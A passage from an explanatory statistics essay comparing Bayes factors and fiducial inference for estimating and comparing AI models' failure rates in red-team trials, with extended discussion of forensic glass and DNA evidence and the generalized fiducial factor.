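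They recommend the log-odds test as the new default, but warn that an ordinary sensitivity check would have missed the problem. When they varied the Beta parameter from 1 to 5 and the spread of the log-odds difference from 1 to 2, the two ranges of Bayes factors did not overlap for the 12 results with extreme proportions. Raising the parameter of a symmetric Beta prior only moves the rates towards 50%, which is the wrong direction for rare events. Independent Beta(1, 999) priors, which have a mean of 0.1%, give a Bayes factor of about 9 in favour of a difference for the aspirin result. So independent priors can also avoid the odd conclusion, as long as they are concentrated on realistic rates.

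The default log-odds test also has a weakness for red teaming, because its prior under "equal rates" gives a probability of only about two in a million to a common rate below 1%. Dablander and colleagues report a result that reflects this. For 0 events in 50 in each group, the "different" hypothesis of the independent test predicts the data seven times better than the "equal" hypothesis of the log-odds test. A red team that wants to use the log-odds test should move the centre of the prior down to the rates it expects.

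### More data and wider priors

The prior's effect on the estimated failure rate fades as trials accumulate. After 20 trials without a failure, the posterior mean is 4.5% under the uniform prior and 0.8% under Beta(1, 99). After 100,000 such trials, both are 0.001%.

The Bayes factors, by contrast, still depend on the prior however many trials are run. If both models pass 1,000 trials without a failure, the factor in favor of equal rates is 501 under the uniform prior and 5.8 under Beta(1, 99). At 100,000 trials each, the factors are about 50,000 and 506. The ratio between them grows from about 10 at 20 trials per model to 86 at 1,000, and approaches 99 as more trials are added.

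The number 99 is the ratio of the two prior densities at a failure rate of zero. With enough clean trials, only rates close to zero fit the data, so each prior affects the result only through its density there. In a posterior distribution, that density multiplies every term and cancels when the distribution is normalized. In a Bayes factor for equality, it appears once for the common rate and twice for the two separate rates, so one copy remains however many trials there are. Cousins (2013) remarks in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* that this can surprise people who are used to seeing the prior's influence disappear in estimation.

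More data still help. Both factors grow without limit, so the two analysts eventually agree that the models have nearly the same rate. The constant ratio between their answers then stops mattering, though it still matters a great deal with 20 trials per model.

Two results from 1957 made the role of the prior famous. In *A Statistical Paradox*, Dennis Lindley (1957) considered a test of whether the true mean of some measurements equals one particular value, the null hypothesis. In his example, he put half of the prior probability on that exact value and spread the other half evenly over an interval around it. He then considered larger and larger samples whose average is always just far enough from the null value to be significant at the 5% level, the usual threshold for rejecting a null hypothesis. With 10 measurements, such a result lowers the probability of the null hypothesis from 50%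 to 16%. With 300, the probability stays at about 50%, and with 100,000 it rises to 95%, although a significance test still rejects the hypothesis.

This happens because a just-significant deviation gets smaller as the sample grows. A tiny deviation in a huge sample fits the null value poorly, but it fits almost every other value in the interval far worse. Statisticians now call this conflict between significance tests and Bayes factors the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. Jeffreys found it in 1935 when comparing two proportions. His table implies that the data stop favouring equality when the gap between the samples reaches about 1.6 standard errors with 40 observations in each sample, and about 3.2 with 100,000. The usual 5% significance threshold is 1.96 standard errors at any sample size.

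The other result, which concerns the width of the prior, is the one that affects small tests. Maurice Bartlett noticed that Lindley's formula had left out the length of the interval. With Bartlett's correction, Lindley's numbers hold for an interval as long as one standard deviation of a single measurement. If the interval is ten times longer, the probability of the null hypothesis after 300 measurements rises from 50% to 91% with the same data. An infinitely long interval makes the null hypothesis certain whatever the data, which Bartlett called a "silly answer". Lovric (2025), in *What the Jeffreys–Lindley Paradox Really Is*, complains that statisticians keep confusing the two results, and sums up the difference as more data in Lindley's case and vaguer priors in Bartlett's. The confusion is understandable because the mathematics can be identical. Robert (2013) shows in *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's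 paradox* that n in the same formula can stand for the sample size or the width of the prior.

A failure rate cannot exceed 1, so no prior for it can be infinitely wide. But if realistic rates are around 1%, a uniform prior is still far too wide, and the 10.8 in the 0-and-0 example is Bartlett's effect on a small scale. The effect also appears in the 3-and-0 example, where the best-fitting pair of rates, 15% and 0%, makes the data nine times as probable as the best-fitting common rate, 7.5%. Averaging over a uniform prior reduces that factor of nine to a Bayes factor of 0.81. Cousins notes that many statisticians welcome this penalty, which they call the Ockham factor, because it counts against hypotheses that allow a wide range of values, but its size still depends on how wide a prior the analyst chose.

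Bartlett's suggested remedy was to narrow the prior as the planned sample grows, because people who collect many observations presumably expect a small effect. Wagenmakers and Ly object that the evidence for equality could then never become strong, and that sample sizes often depend on money and convenience. The point about money holds for red teaming, since a regulator who can afford only 20 expert attacks learns nothing about the failure rate from that limit.

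Lovric would replace exact equality with a margin, so that the hypothesis becomes "the rates differ by less than some amount that matters". This is attractive for safety testing, since nobody needs two models to have identical failure rates and a regulator can defend a margin in plain words. The Bayes factor still depends on the prior, though, because rates outside the margin need a distribution, and spreading it too widely favours near-equality. Wagenmakers and Ly also show that the conflict with ordinary significance tests remains when a narrow range replaces the exact null value. Lovric avoids it only by changing the significance test as well.

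### The prior as part of the hypothesis

Many Bayesians would reply that this dependence on the prior is not a flaw. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, and "the rates are different" makes no definite prediction until we specify which rates are plausible. Under a uniform prior, the hypothesis is that each model might fail at any rate, while under Beta(1, 99) it is that both models probably fail around 1% of the time or less. Two clean runs are strong evidence against the first hypothesis and almost no evidence against the second, so a method should not give the same number for both. *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios* (2026) makes the same general point, that different priors encode different hypotheses and theoretical commitments.

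The reply also covers very wide priors, which favour equality. Robert finds this deeply coherent, since someone who is completely undecided about the rates under "different" has no reason to choose that hypothesis over a precise one. *Intrinsic tests for the equality of two correlated proportions* (Consonni and La Rocca, 2018) examines the practical side for paired data, such as answers from the same people before and after a speech. Consonni and La Rocca argue that a diffuse prior favours equality unduly because it wastes probability on regions that the data were never likely to support. Since nobody would test equality unless it were at least reasonable, they want the prior under "different" to concentrate around equal rates. Jeffreys made a similar point in 1948, writing that merely suggesting a parameter is zero implies some presumption that it is fairly small.

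Lindley defends the use of priors with a theorem by Leonard Savage. Savage set out axioms for rational choice and proved that anyone who obeys them must act as if they had a prior distribution. An analyst who refuses to state a prior therefore either acts as if they had one or breaks an axiom.

This is hard to fault as an account of how one person should reason, but Savage's theorem does not require the developer or the regulator to accept the other's prior. *Comment on "Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited"* (2010) points out that, after Bartlett's correction, two Bayesians could strongly disagree. The developer and the regulator may also have an interest in disagreeing. A developer who wants to show that a new model is no worse than the old one can choose a uniform prior, run 20 easy trials on each, and report strong evidence of equality. Lovric calls this kind of practice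 "posterior probability hacking".

*A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) treats each choice of Beta parameters as a claim about the world that readers can dispute. Al-Labadi and colleagues want analysts to check such claims against the data. Under Beta(1, 99), the probability of three or more failures in 20 trials is only 0.4%, so the old model's three failures in the 3-and-0 example are a good reason to drop that prior. The same check can never give a reason to drop the uniform prior, because that prior makes every count from 0 to 20 equally probable.

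## Fiducial distributions for a failure rate

A developer who is free to choose a prior could choose one that favors its own model, so a regulator might prefer a method that needs no prior. The statistician Ronald Fisher proposed such a method, fiducial inference, in 1930. It turns data into a probability distribution for an unknown quantity by inverting the process that generated the data.

Fisher objected to using a uniform prior to express ignorance. A prior uniform in the failure rate p gives rates below 1% a probability of 1%, while one uniform in the square root of p gives them 10%. Someone who knows nothing about p has no reason to prefer either. Taraldsen and Lindqvist (2017) hold in *Conditional fiducial models* that this objection is still valid, despite decades of work on default priors.

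### Fisher's argument for one measurement

Suppose an instrument measures an unknown quantity μ with a random error U, so that the reading is

Y = μ + U,

and that U has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the reading is 10, then μ = 10 − U. Nobody knows which value U took, but we do know its distribution. Fisher kept using that distribution after seeing the reading, which makes μ = 10 − U a random quantity too, with a normal distribution centred on 10. There is then a 95% fiducial probability that μ lies between 8.04 and 11.96. The usual 95% confidence interval has the same limits, and so does the Bayesian interval under a flat prior for μ.

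The controversial step is leaving the distribution of U unchanged after seeing the reading. Someone who already believed that μ was near 8 would conclude from a reading of 10 that the error was probably close to 2, so Fisher's argument only suits people who have no such belief. In *Generalized Fiducial Inference*, Hannig, Iyer and colleagues (2016) trace most of the philosophical disputes over the method to this step. They consider it reasonable when there is no prior information.

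### Decline and revival

With continuous data and a single unknown parameter, Fisher's intervals usually coincided with confidence intervals, which contain the true value at their stated rate over many repetitions. In 1935 he applied the fiducial argument to the difference between the means of two normal samples with unknown variances. The resulting test did not have its stated error rate. Jeffreys later derived the same test from a prior, but Fisher rejected the derivation because he saw no justification for the prior.

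The problems with fiducial inference got worse with more parameters. In *Distributions for Parameters*, Reid describes a 1959 example of Stein's in which someone measures many unknown means to estimate the sum of their squares. The fiducial distribution for that sum is centred too high, and the error grows with the number of means. By the end of the century, fiducial inference was mostly of historical interest. One historian of statistics called it Fisher's "one great failure", although Bradley Efron suggested in 1998 that it might yet become a big hit.

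Applied work revived fiducial inference. Around 1990, Tsui and Weerahandi developed tests and intervals for problems that had no exact solution, and other statisticians later noticed that the fiducial argument could produce every such interval published by then. Hannig (2009), in *On Generalized Fiducial Inference*, turned the argument into a general method. Hannig makes more modest claims than Fisher did, does not expect a theory free of paradoxes, and judges each fiducial distribution by how often its intervals contain the true value in simulations. Forensic statisticians have since used such distributions to build the generalized fiducial factor, a counterpart of the Bayes factor.

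### The density for continuous data

The recipe starts with an equation that produces the data from the parameter θ and a random part U whose distribution is known. For continuous data, and under some technical conditions, inverting that equation gives the fiducial density

r(θ | y) ∝ f(y | θ) · J(y, θ).

Here f(y | θ) is the likelihood, and J measures how fast the data change as θ changes and the random part stays fixed. With several observations or parameters, J combines many such derivatives into one number. In the instrument example, raising μ raises the reading by the same amount, so J is 1.

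In a second example, J affects the shape of the fiducial density. Suppose the time T, in hours, that an expert needs to jailbreak a model is θU, where θ is the model's average time and U has an exponential distribution with mean 1. The derivative of T with respect to θ is U, so for an observed time t, J is t/θ. Multiplying J by the likelihood, (1/θ)e^(−t/θ), gives a fiducial density proportional to (1/θ²)e^(−t/θ). A Bayesian with a prior proportional to 1/θ would get the same answer.

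J takes the place of the prior in Bayes' rule, but it can depend on the data. The fiducial distribution is also a Bayesian posterior if J splits into a function of the data times a function of θ, as it does here. Otherwise, no prior chosen before the data gives the same result. Hannig and colleagues study one such case, in which observations are uniformly distributed between θ and θ². In their simulations, the fiducial limits had their stated coverage at every setting, while limits from a flat prior covered θ less often than stated, especially with few observations and a large θ.

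### Inverting the trials

This formula doesn't work for counts. A small change in the failure rate usually leaves the number of failures unchanged, so there is no useful derivative. The analyst has to invert the process directly, and Murph, Hannig and Williams (2023) show how in *Introduction to Generalized Fiducial Inference*.

Deriving a fiducial distribution for a failure rate p begins with a way of simulating n trials. For each trial, a computer draws a number uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and records a failure if the number is below p. Each trial then fails with probability p, as the binomial model requires.

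Now suppose we have observed k failures in n trials and want to work backwards to p. We draw n fresh random numbers and ask which values of p would have produced exactly k failures from them. For example, with one failure in five trials and fresh numbers of 0.08, 0.21, 0.47, 0.66 and 0.90, p must be above 0.08 and no higher than 0.21. In general, p must lie between the kth smallest number and the next one up.

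Each new set of random numbers gives a different interval. Over many sets, the two ends have these distributions:

lower end: Beta(k, n − k + 1)
upper end: Beta(k + 1, n − k).

For the old model in the 3-and-0 example, the lower end is Beta(3, 18), with a mean of 14.3%, and the upper end is Beta(4, 17), with a mean of 19.0%.

The interval for the old model's failure rate lies entirely below 10% with probability 0.13, lies entirely above it with probability 0.68, and contains 10% with probability 0.19. In a theory that Arthur Dempster developed in the 1960s, these are the probabilities that the claim "the old model fails less than 10% of the time" is true, false and undecided. The undecided probability equals the binomial probability of exactly k failures at the threshold rate, here 10%, so it is large when that rate fits the observed count well.

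### Reducing the interval to one distribution

Hannig finds Dempster's approach honest but thinks most practitioners want a single distribution. Any rule for picking a point inside the interval produces one, so many are possible.

One rule picks an end by tossing a coin. The resulting density is the average of the two Beta densities, and this is the version that Hannig recommends. Other statisticians prefer the geometric mean, as Murph and colleagues report: multiply the two densities, take the square root and rescale. Apart from constants, the densities are

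p^(k − 1) · (1 − p)^(n − k) and p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k − 1),

and the square root of their product is

p^(k − 1/2) · (1 − p)^(n − k − 1/2).

The geometric mean is the density of Beta(k + 1/2, n − k + 1/2), which is the posterior under the Jeffreys prior.

The average is not a Bayesian posterior. Dividing its density by the likelihood gives the prior it would need, which is proportional to [k(1 − p) + (n − k)p] / [p(1 − p)]. This prior depends on k, which is unknown before testing.

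Hannig compared five rules in simulations with 3 to 1,000 trials and true rates from 1% to 99%. The average did best, and the Jeffreys posterior usually did almost as well. The posterior under the uniform prior, which also fits Hannig's definition of a fiducial distribution, did much worse than the others. This supports the average as a general-purpose method, though the simulations included no rate below 1%.

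Bowater (2019), in *Organic fiducial inference*, uses a related method that spreads probability over each interval according to a function the analyst chooses. For 1 failure in 10 trials, switching that function from the uniform prior to the Jeffreys prior barely changed the fiducial distribution, whereas the same switch changed the Bayesian posterior a lot. The function has little effect on the fiducial distribution because it only determines how probability is spread within each narrow interval. Bowater makes an exception for very small samples and for counts of 0 or n, which includes the zero-failure result a developer hopes for.

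### Zero failures

If none of the n trials failed, p can be anything from 0 up to the smallest of the n random numbers. The lower end of this interval is always exactly 0, so Hannig and colleagues define Beta(0, n + 1) as a distribution with all of its probability at 0.

The coin toss picks that end half the time, so the average gives a probability of 1/2 to a failure rate of exactly zero, whether there have been one, 20 or a million clean trials. The 1/2 comes entirely from the coin and is not evidence that a model has an even chance of never failing.

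The geometric mean also needs care, because a distribution concentrated at one point has no density to multiply. Another of Hannig's rules handles this case by picking a point inside the interval at random, with its position between the two ends following a Beta(1/2, 1/2) distribution. When there are no failures, this gives Beta(1/2, n + 1/2), which is the same formula with k set to 0.

The table compares the results for 0 failures in 20 trials, with the posterior under the uniform prior for reference.

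| Distribution for p | 95% upper limit | Probability that p is below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Lower end | 0% | 1 |
| Geometric mean (Jeffreys posterior) | 9.0% | 0.48 |
| Average of the two ends | 10.9% | 0.59 |
| Posterior under the uniform prior | 13.3% | 0.19 |
| Upper end | 13.9% | 0.18 |

For the upper end, the probability of exceeding p is (1 − p)^20, which equals 0.05 at the limit of 13.9%. The average has only half of its probability above zero, so its limit is the rate at which (1 − p)^20 equals 0.10. The limit for the geometric mean has to be found numerically.

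The 13.9% is also the exact (Clopper–Pearson) upper confidence limit. "Exact" means that the limit is guaranteed to fall below the true failure rate in at most 5% of repeated tests, whatever that rate is. A model that fails 13.9% of the time passes 20 trials in a row with a probability of 5%, so a lower limit would break this guarantee.

The two compromises do break the guarantee. If the true rate is just above 10.9%, an analyst who uses the average will report too low a limit after every clean run, which happens 10% of the time. With the geometric mean, the error rate is 15% when the true rate is just above 9.0%. Taraldsen and Lindqvist point out that fiducial distributions for discrete data cannot give exact confidence statements at every level. If the true rate is below 9%, however, none of the three limits is too low, whatever the count. A regulator who wants the guarantee should use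 the upper end and accept that it is very cautious about safe models.

Adding randomness to the experiment can make the error rate exactly 5%. Fisher suggested this, and W. L. Stevens worked out the details in 1950. *On randomized confidence intervals for the binomial probability* (2013) describes the method, which adds a random number V between 0 and 1 to the count. After 20 clean trials, the upper limit is the rate p at which V · (1 − p)^20 equals 0.05. The limit is close to 13.9% if V is close to 1, 10.9% if V is 0.5 (the same as for the average), and 3.4% if V is 0.1. It is hard to imagine anyone using this method for safety tests, because two laboratories with identical results could publish very different limits if they drew different values of V, which is unrelated to the model.

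Clean runs also illustrate an objection from Lindley, who argued in 1958 that an analyst should be able to use the fiducial distribution from half the data as the prior for the other half and get the same answer as from all the data at once. Suppose the new model passes 10 trials and then 10 more. After the first batch, the average gives a probability of 1/2 to a failure rate of zero. The remaining probability follows a Beta(1, 10) distribution, under which the second batch is clean with probability 1/2. Bayes' rule therefore raises the probability of a zero rate to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25), or 2/3, whereas the fiducial distribution from all 20 trials still gives it a probability of 1/2.

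Hannig replies that fiducial distributions generally fail Lindley's test unless they are Bayesian posteriors, and prefers good long-run performance to passing the test. That position is defensible for a single report but awkward for a regulator who receives results in batches, because the answer depends on whether the regulator updates after each batch or pools all the batches.

### Comparing two models

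We can use the same intervals to assess the developer's claim that the new model fails less often than the old one. We draw 20 random numbers for each model and compute both intervals. The claim is certainly true if the new model's whole interval lies below the old model's, certainly false if it lies above, and undecided if the intervals overlap.

In the 3-and-0 example, the new model's interval runs from 0 to the smallest of its 20 numbers. The old model's interval runs from the third smallest of its numbers to the fourth. The claim is therefore certainly true unless the three smallest of all 40 numbers belong to the old model, and the probability of that is

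(20/40) · (19/39) · (18/38) = 0.115.

So the claim is certainly true with probability 0.885. It is never certainly false, because the new model's interval always starts at 0, so the remaining 0.115 is undecided. Depending on how the analyst reduces the intervals, the fiducial probability that the new model is safer can be anything from 0.885 to 1.

The 0.115 is also the one-sided p-value of Fisher's exact test, the standard significance test for small tables of counts. If the two models are equally safe, and three of the 40 trials were going to fail whichever model they tested, this is the probability that chance alone would assign all three to the old model. There are 9,880 ways to choose three trials out of 40, and 1,140 of them fall entirely within the old model's 20, which gives a ratio of 0.115. This is well above the usual 5% threshold, so the test would not reject the hypothesis that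 the models are equally safe.

For any pair of counts, the lowest fiducial probability that the new model is safer equals one minus the p-value of Fisher's exact test, because the fiducial calculation counts how many of the smallest random numbers belong to each model, just as Fisher's test counts the failures. A p-value is normally not the probability that a hypothesis is true or false, but here the fiducial argument lets us read one minus the p-value as the probability that the claim is settled in the developer's favour.

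The single distributions fall within the range. The average gives a probability of 0.958, or odds of about 23 to 1. *Bayesian, frequentist and fiducial intervals for the difference between two binomial proportions* (2021) uses the geometric mean for each rate and notes that the interval for the difference is the same as under the Jeffreys prior. The odds under the geometric mean must therefore also equal the Jeffreys result of 34 to 1. A sceptical regulator would choose the lowest fiducial probability, which corresponds to odds of only 7.7 to 1, less than half the 17.7 to 1 under the uniform prior.

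The range is narrower when both models have failed. In AISI's July incident, Mythos 5 failed in 9 of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. If the runs had been independent, the fiducial probability that Mythos 5 had the higher failure rate would lie between 0.983 and 0.998, which would be fairly strong evidence whichever reduction the analyst chose. The runs were not independent, so these figures probably overstate the evidence.

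In the 0-and-0 example, both intervals start at 0 and always overlap, so they never determine which model is safer. The fiducial probability that the new model is safer can therefore be anything from 0 to 1. The geometric mean gives 1/2, by symmetry. The average gives probability 3/8 to each model being safer and 1/4 to both having a failure rate of exactly zero, and again these numbers would be the same after a million clean trials each. Of these answers, the full range from 0 to 1 describes the evidence best.

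### When the tester planned to stop

Suppose a model passes 19 trials and fails the 20th. Does it matter whether the tester had planned to run 20 trials or to continue until the first failure?

A Bayesian with a fixed prior gets the same posterior under either plan, because the probability of the data is proportional to p(1 − p)^19 in both cases. Under a uniform prior, for instance, the posterior probability that the failure rate is below 5% is 0.28 either way. The idea that proportional likelihoods should lead to the same conclusions is called the strong likelihood principle. Hannig (2014), in *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"*, shows that fiducial inference violates it.

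If the tester planned to stop at the first failure, Hannig's formulas say that the fiducial probability of a rate below p lies between

1 − (1 − p)^19 and 1 − (1 − p)^20.

At p = 5%, that is a range of 0.62 to 0.64. If the tester planned 20 trials, the upper bound is the same, but the lower bound drops to

1 − (1 − p)^20 − 20p(1 − p)^19,

and the range at 5% becomes 0.26 to 0.64. Averaging the two bounds gives 0.63 under one plan and 0.45 under the other, so a developer could claim that the rate is probably below 5% or admit that it probably isn't, with exactly the same 20 results.

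Hannig's explanation for the gap between the bounds is that fiducial inference also uses results close to the observed one that the experiment could have produced, and these differ between the two designs. For a tester who stops at the first failure, the neighbouring result is a failure on the 19th trial, which would suggest almost the same failure rate as the observed result. With 20 planned trials, the neighbouring result is no failures at all, which would suggest a much lower rate.

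The Jeffreys prior also depends on the plan because, as Reid explains, its formula uses the information that an experiment is expected to provide. For a test that stops at the first failure, the prior is proportional to 1/(p√(1 − p)) instead of 1/√(p(1 − p)). The resulting probability of a rate below 5% is 0.63, compared with 0.43 for 20 planned trials.

But the fiducial result also depends on how the analyst writes down the process. Hannig generates the length of the whole test from a single random number. We could instead draw one number per trial, as in the binomial case, and stop at the first one below p. If the first failure comes on the 20th trial, p is above the 20th number and no higher than any of the other 19. The 20th number is therefore the smallest, and p lies between it and the second smallest. We get the same interval for 1 failure in 20 planned trials, so the range is 0.26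 to 0.64 under either plan.

Hannig acknowledged in 2009 that different equations for the same data can lead to different fiducial distributions, and advised analysts to use the equation that matches the physical process when they know that process. Red-team trials happen one at a time, which is a good reason to draw one number per trial.

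## Forensic glass evidence and the generalized fiducial factor

A fiducial distribution describes an unknown quantity such as a failure rate, but it does not measure how strongly the data favour one hypothesis over another. *Generalized Fiducial Factor* (Williams, Ommen and Hannig, 2023) builds such a measure from fiducial distributions for use in criminal trials. The prosecution and the defence have opposite interests, as a developer and a regulator may, and each could choose a prior distribution that helps its case. The samples are also often tiny, and in the paper's main example each case consists of five glass measurements.

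### The source problem

Suppose a burglar breaks a window, and the police later find tiny glass fragments on a suspect's clothes. The prosecution's hypothesis is that the fragments came from the broken window, and the defence's is that they came from some other window. Forensic statisticians call the broken window the specific source and the other windows the alternative sources. The fragments on the clothes, whose source is unknown, are often called the questioned fragments.

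A laboratory can measure the chemical elements in the questioned fragments and compare them with those in fragments known to come from the broken window. A close match is weak evidence if many windows have similar glass, so the laboratory also needs a database of other windows to estimate how common the composition is.

Ommen and Saunders (2019), in *Reconciling the Bayes Factor and Likelihood Ratio*, give the Bayes factor for this problem. In words, it is

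The Bayes factor is the average probability of the questioned fragments if they came from the broken window, divided by their average probability if they came from another window.

The top average covers the possible properties of the broken window, weighted by a posterior distribution based on the known fragments. The bottom average does the same for the population of other windows, using the database. (For continuous measurements, "probability" here means probability density.) Lindley's 1977 version, which *A Note on the Specific Source Identification Problem in Forensic Science* (2015) retraces, assumes that the population is so well studied that the analyst can treat its properties as known, so only the broken window's properties need a prior.

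A different question is whether two traces, such as fingerprints from separate crime scenes, share an unidentified source. Neumann and Ausdemore (2019) warn in *Defence Against the Modern Arts* that analysts often confuse the two questions. In their simulations, using the ratio for the second question to answer the first tended to overstate the evidence, and that ratio sometimes favoured the prosecution when the correct one favoured the defence.

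The Bayes factor is the usual measure in Europe. Cereda, Corradi and Viscardi (2026) report in *A Decision-Theoretic Framework for Comparing Likelihood Ratio Methods* that the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes and the UK's Forensic Science Regulator both promote it. Neumann and Ausdemore explain that an expert who has examined only the glass cannot say how probable the prosecution's hypothesis was beforehand, so supporters want the expert to report the Bayes factor and leave the prior odds to the judge or jury. Critics of the Bayesian approach are mostly in the United States, and their alternatives usually try to approximate a likelihood ratio without a prior. Ommen and Saunders complain that forensic scientists call both the Bayes factor and these approximations a "likelihood ratio", which makes them hard to compare.

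### A DNA profile that is not in the database

The forensic problem closest to a red-team test with zero failures arises when a suspect's DNA profile matches the crime stain but does not appear in the database. Investigators sometimes use markers on the Y chromosome to find a man's DNA in a sample that contains mostly a woman's. These markers have so many possible profiles that databases miss most of them. Cereda and Gill (2019) study this problem in *A nonparametric Bayesian approach to the rare type match problem*.

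If the suspect left the stain, a match is certain, barring laboratory errors. If someone else did, the probability of a match is the share of men in the population who have that profile. The ratio in favour of the prosecution is therefore one divided by that share. But the profile does not appear in the database, so estimating the share from the database would give zero and make the evidence infinitely strong.

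One remedy is to add the stain itself to the database. The profile then appears once among n + 1, and the ratio is n + 1. A Bayesian can instead give the unknown share a Beta(a, b) prior. After one occurrence in n + 1 profiles, the posterior is Beta(a + 1, b + n), and dividing one by its mean gives

Bayes factor = (a + b + n + 1)/(a + 1).

For the uniform prior this is (n + 3)/2, which Cereda and colleagues describe as the more conservative choice. The table applies the formula to two database sizes.

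| Prior for the profile's share | Database of 20 | Database of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), uniform | 11.5 | 501.5 |
| Beta(1/2, 1/2), Jeffreys | 14.7 | 668 |
| Beta(1, 99) | 60.5 | 550.5 |
| Beta(0.1, 0.9) | 20 | 911 |
| No prior, n + 1 | 21 | 1,001 |

With 20 profiles, the choice of prior changes the answer by a factor of five. With 1,000, the effect of b almost disappears, but the effect of a remains however large the database becomes. For a between 0 and 1, that effect is at most a factor of two, because the stain provides one definite occurrence. The prior matters more in a red-team test with no failures, because there is no such occurrence. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the posterior mean failure rate is about ten times lower under Beta(0.1, 0.9) than under the uniform prior.

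Cereda and colleagues compared nine methods on simulated populations. In the population they examined most closely, every method gave a ratio above 100 to every match, even when an unrelated man shared the profile. Some misleading results are unavoidable, since a match always favours the prosecution in this model. The right size for the ratio is harder to settle. The most detailed methods, which estimate a profile's probability from its separate markers, were the best at telling true matches from coincidental ones. But they also overstated the evidence most, probably because they assigned probability to many profiles that nobody has and so underestimated how common the real ones are.

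### One number or a range

Experts who calculate 501.5 may disagree about whether to report only that number. Under the uniform prior and with a database of 1,000, the profile's share of the population has a 95% probability of lying between about 1 in 4,100 and 1 in 180. One expert might therefore report a range from 180 to 4,100. Another would say that 501.5 is enough, since it already averages over all the possible shares.

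Many Bayesians take the second view, including Taroni, Bozza and colleagues in their 2016 article *Dismissal of the Illusion of Uncertainty in the Assessment of a Likelihood Ratio*. On this view, a Bayes factor describes what the expert knows, so an interval around it would count the same uncertainty twice.

Lund and Iyer (2017), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, object that under Bayes' rule jurors should use their own likelihood ratio, which may differ from the expert's. The prosecution's or the defence's hypothesis usually covers several scenarios, and the weights an expert gives them are personal. The two NIST statisticians want experts to state criteria for a reasonable model and then report the range of ratios across all models that meet them. The expert would repeat this with stricter and looser criteria to show how much the answer depends on the assumptions. Lund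 and Iyer call the set of assumptions a lattice and the resulting ranges an uncertainty pyramid.

In *A response to “Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence”* (2018), Gittelson, Berger and colleagues sharply accuse them of attacking a practice that nobody recommends. Jurors are free to accept, reject or modify an expert's ratio, and the expert has to explain in court how she reached it. Gittelson and colleagues deny that a ratio has a "true value" that the expert could miss. But they agree that trying other assumptions is good practice, and say that experts already do it.

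The two sides therefore disagree less than the tone suggests. They still differ over whether a single expert's ratio needs a margin of error, but that matters less to a developer and a regulator than how much the ratio changes when someone else chooses the assumptions. The table above shows this, though only for five ways of analysing the same data. The range from 180 to 4,100 does not, because it all comes from one prior. Lund and Iyer's proposal is useful to parties who distrust each other because it makes them state in advance which assumptions they would accept.

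### How the generalized fiducial factor works

Williams and colleagues wanted a single number that did not require either side's prior. Their generalized fiducial factor, or GFF, copies the Bayes factor above but replaces its two posterior distributions with fiducial ones:

GFF = ∫ f_s(y_u | θ_s) · r_s(θ_s | y_s) dθ_s / ∫ f_a(y_u | θ_a) · r_a(θ_a | y_a) dθ_a.

Here y_u stands for the measurements of the questioned fragments, y_s for those of the known fragments, and y_a for the database. The unknown properties of the broken window are θ_s, and those of the population of windows are θ_a. Each f is a likelihood, and each r is a fiducial distribution, built by inverting an equation that describes how the data arise.

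For the broken window, that equation is

measurement = window average + A · (random noise),

where the noise is normal and the matrix A determines how much fragments of the same window differ. For the database, the equation has an overall average, a deviation for each window and the noise within a window. To estimate the top of the ratio, a computer draws many possible pairs of window average and A from the fiducial distribution. It then calculates how probable the questioned fragments are for each pair and averages the results. The bottom works in much the same way, with one shortcut that matters later.

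The GFF requires data other than the measurements it evaluates. If the laboratory had only the questioned fragments, there would be no fiducial distribution for the broken window, and so nothing to average over in the numerator. A few known fragments may also be too few. With p elements, the equation has p averages and p² entries in A as unknowns, while m known fragments provide only m · p numbers. The fiducial formula therefore works only if m is at least p + 1, so three known fragments can support at most two elements.

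Learning from other data first also solves a problem with vague priors. A flat prior over a quantity with no upper limit has no finite total, so an analyst could multiply it by any constant, and the Bayes factor would change by the same constant. Once the analyst has used the known fragments to update such a prior into a proper distribution, the constant cancels. The GFF uses fiducial distributions that are already proper.

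### Calibration and discrimination

Any ratio can mislead in a single case, so statisticians test a method on many cases where they know the truth. They first check discrimination, which is how well the ratios separate cases in which the prosecution is right from cases in which the defence is. A common score is the probability that a random case of the first kind gets a higher ratio than a random case of the second. Multiplying every ratio by 1,000 would leave this score unchanged, although it would exaggerate the evidence in the prosecution's favour.

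A calibration test detects the exaggeration. If a method is calibrated, a ratio of 10 occurs ten times as often when the prosecution is right as when the defence is. The ratios therefore average at most 1 in cases where the defence is right, so no more than one such case in r can have a ratio of r or higher. Hannig and Iyer (2021), in *Testing for calibration discrepancy of reported likelihood ratios in forensic science*, consider this average a weak test, because a few enormous ratios can change it completely from one sample to the next.

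They instead check one range of ratios at a time. For ratios between a and b, let L be the share of prosecution-true cases that fall in the range. Let R be the share that should fall there according to the defence-true cases, with each case weighted by its ratio. The calibration discrepancy is

log₁₀(L) − log₁₀(R).

If 1% of defence-true cases have ratios of about 10, then 10% of prosecution-true cases should have them. If only 1% do, the discrepancy is −1, and the ratios of 10 should have been 1. Hannig and Iyer also use a fiducial method to calculate confidence limits for the discrepancy.

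Their examples show that a method can discriminate well but be badly calibrated. A method for comparing car paint scored 0.982 out of 1 for discrimination, but a ratio it reported as 12,000 overstated the evidence by a factor of between 1,000 and 100,000, so the ratio should have been between 0.12 and 12. A method for glass, tested on 200 objects, scored 0.958 for discrimination and overstated ratios between 10 and 1,000. There were too few test cases to assess ratios above 1,000.

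### The glass study

Williams and colleagues tested the GFF on glass from 979 windows, which the Netherlands Forensic Institute had collected over about ten years of casework. They used 659 of the windows, with three measurements each, as the database. The other 320 had five measurements each, which the team split into three known and two questioned measurements.

Each of the 320 windows had three known measurements and two questioned ones. Comparing a window's questioned measurements with its own known ones gave 320 cases in which the prosecution is right. Comparing them with another window's known measurements gave 102,080 possible cases in which the defence is right. The team sampled 3,000 of these and later dropped one because a rival method crashed on it. Of the 18 elements in the data, they used only the two that varied most, lead and rubidium. With three known measurements, the fiducial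 formula could not have handled more than two elements anyway.

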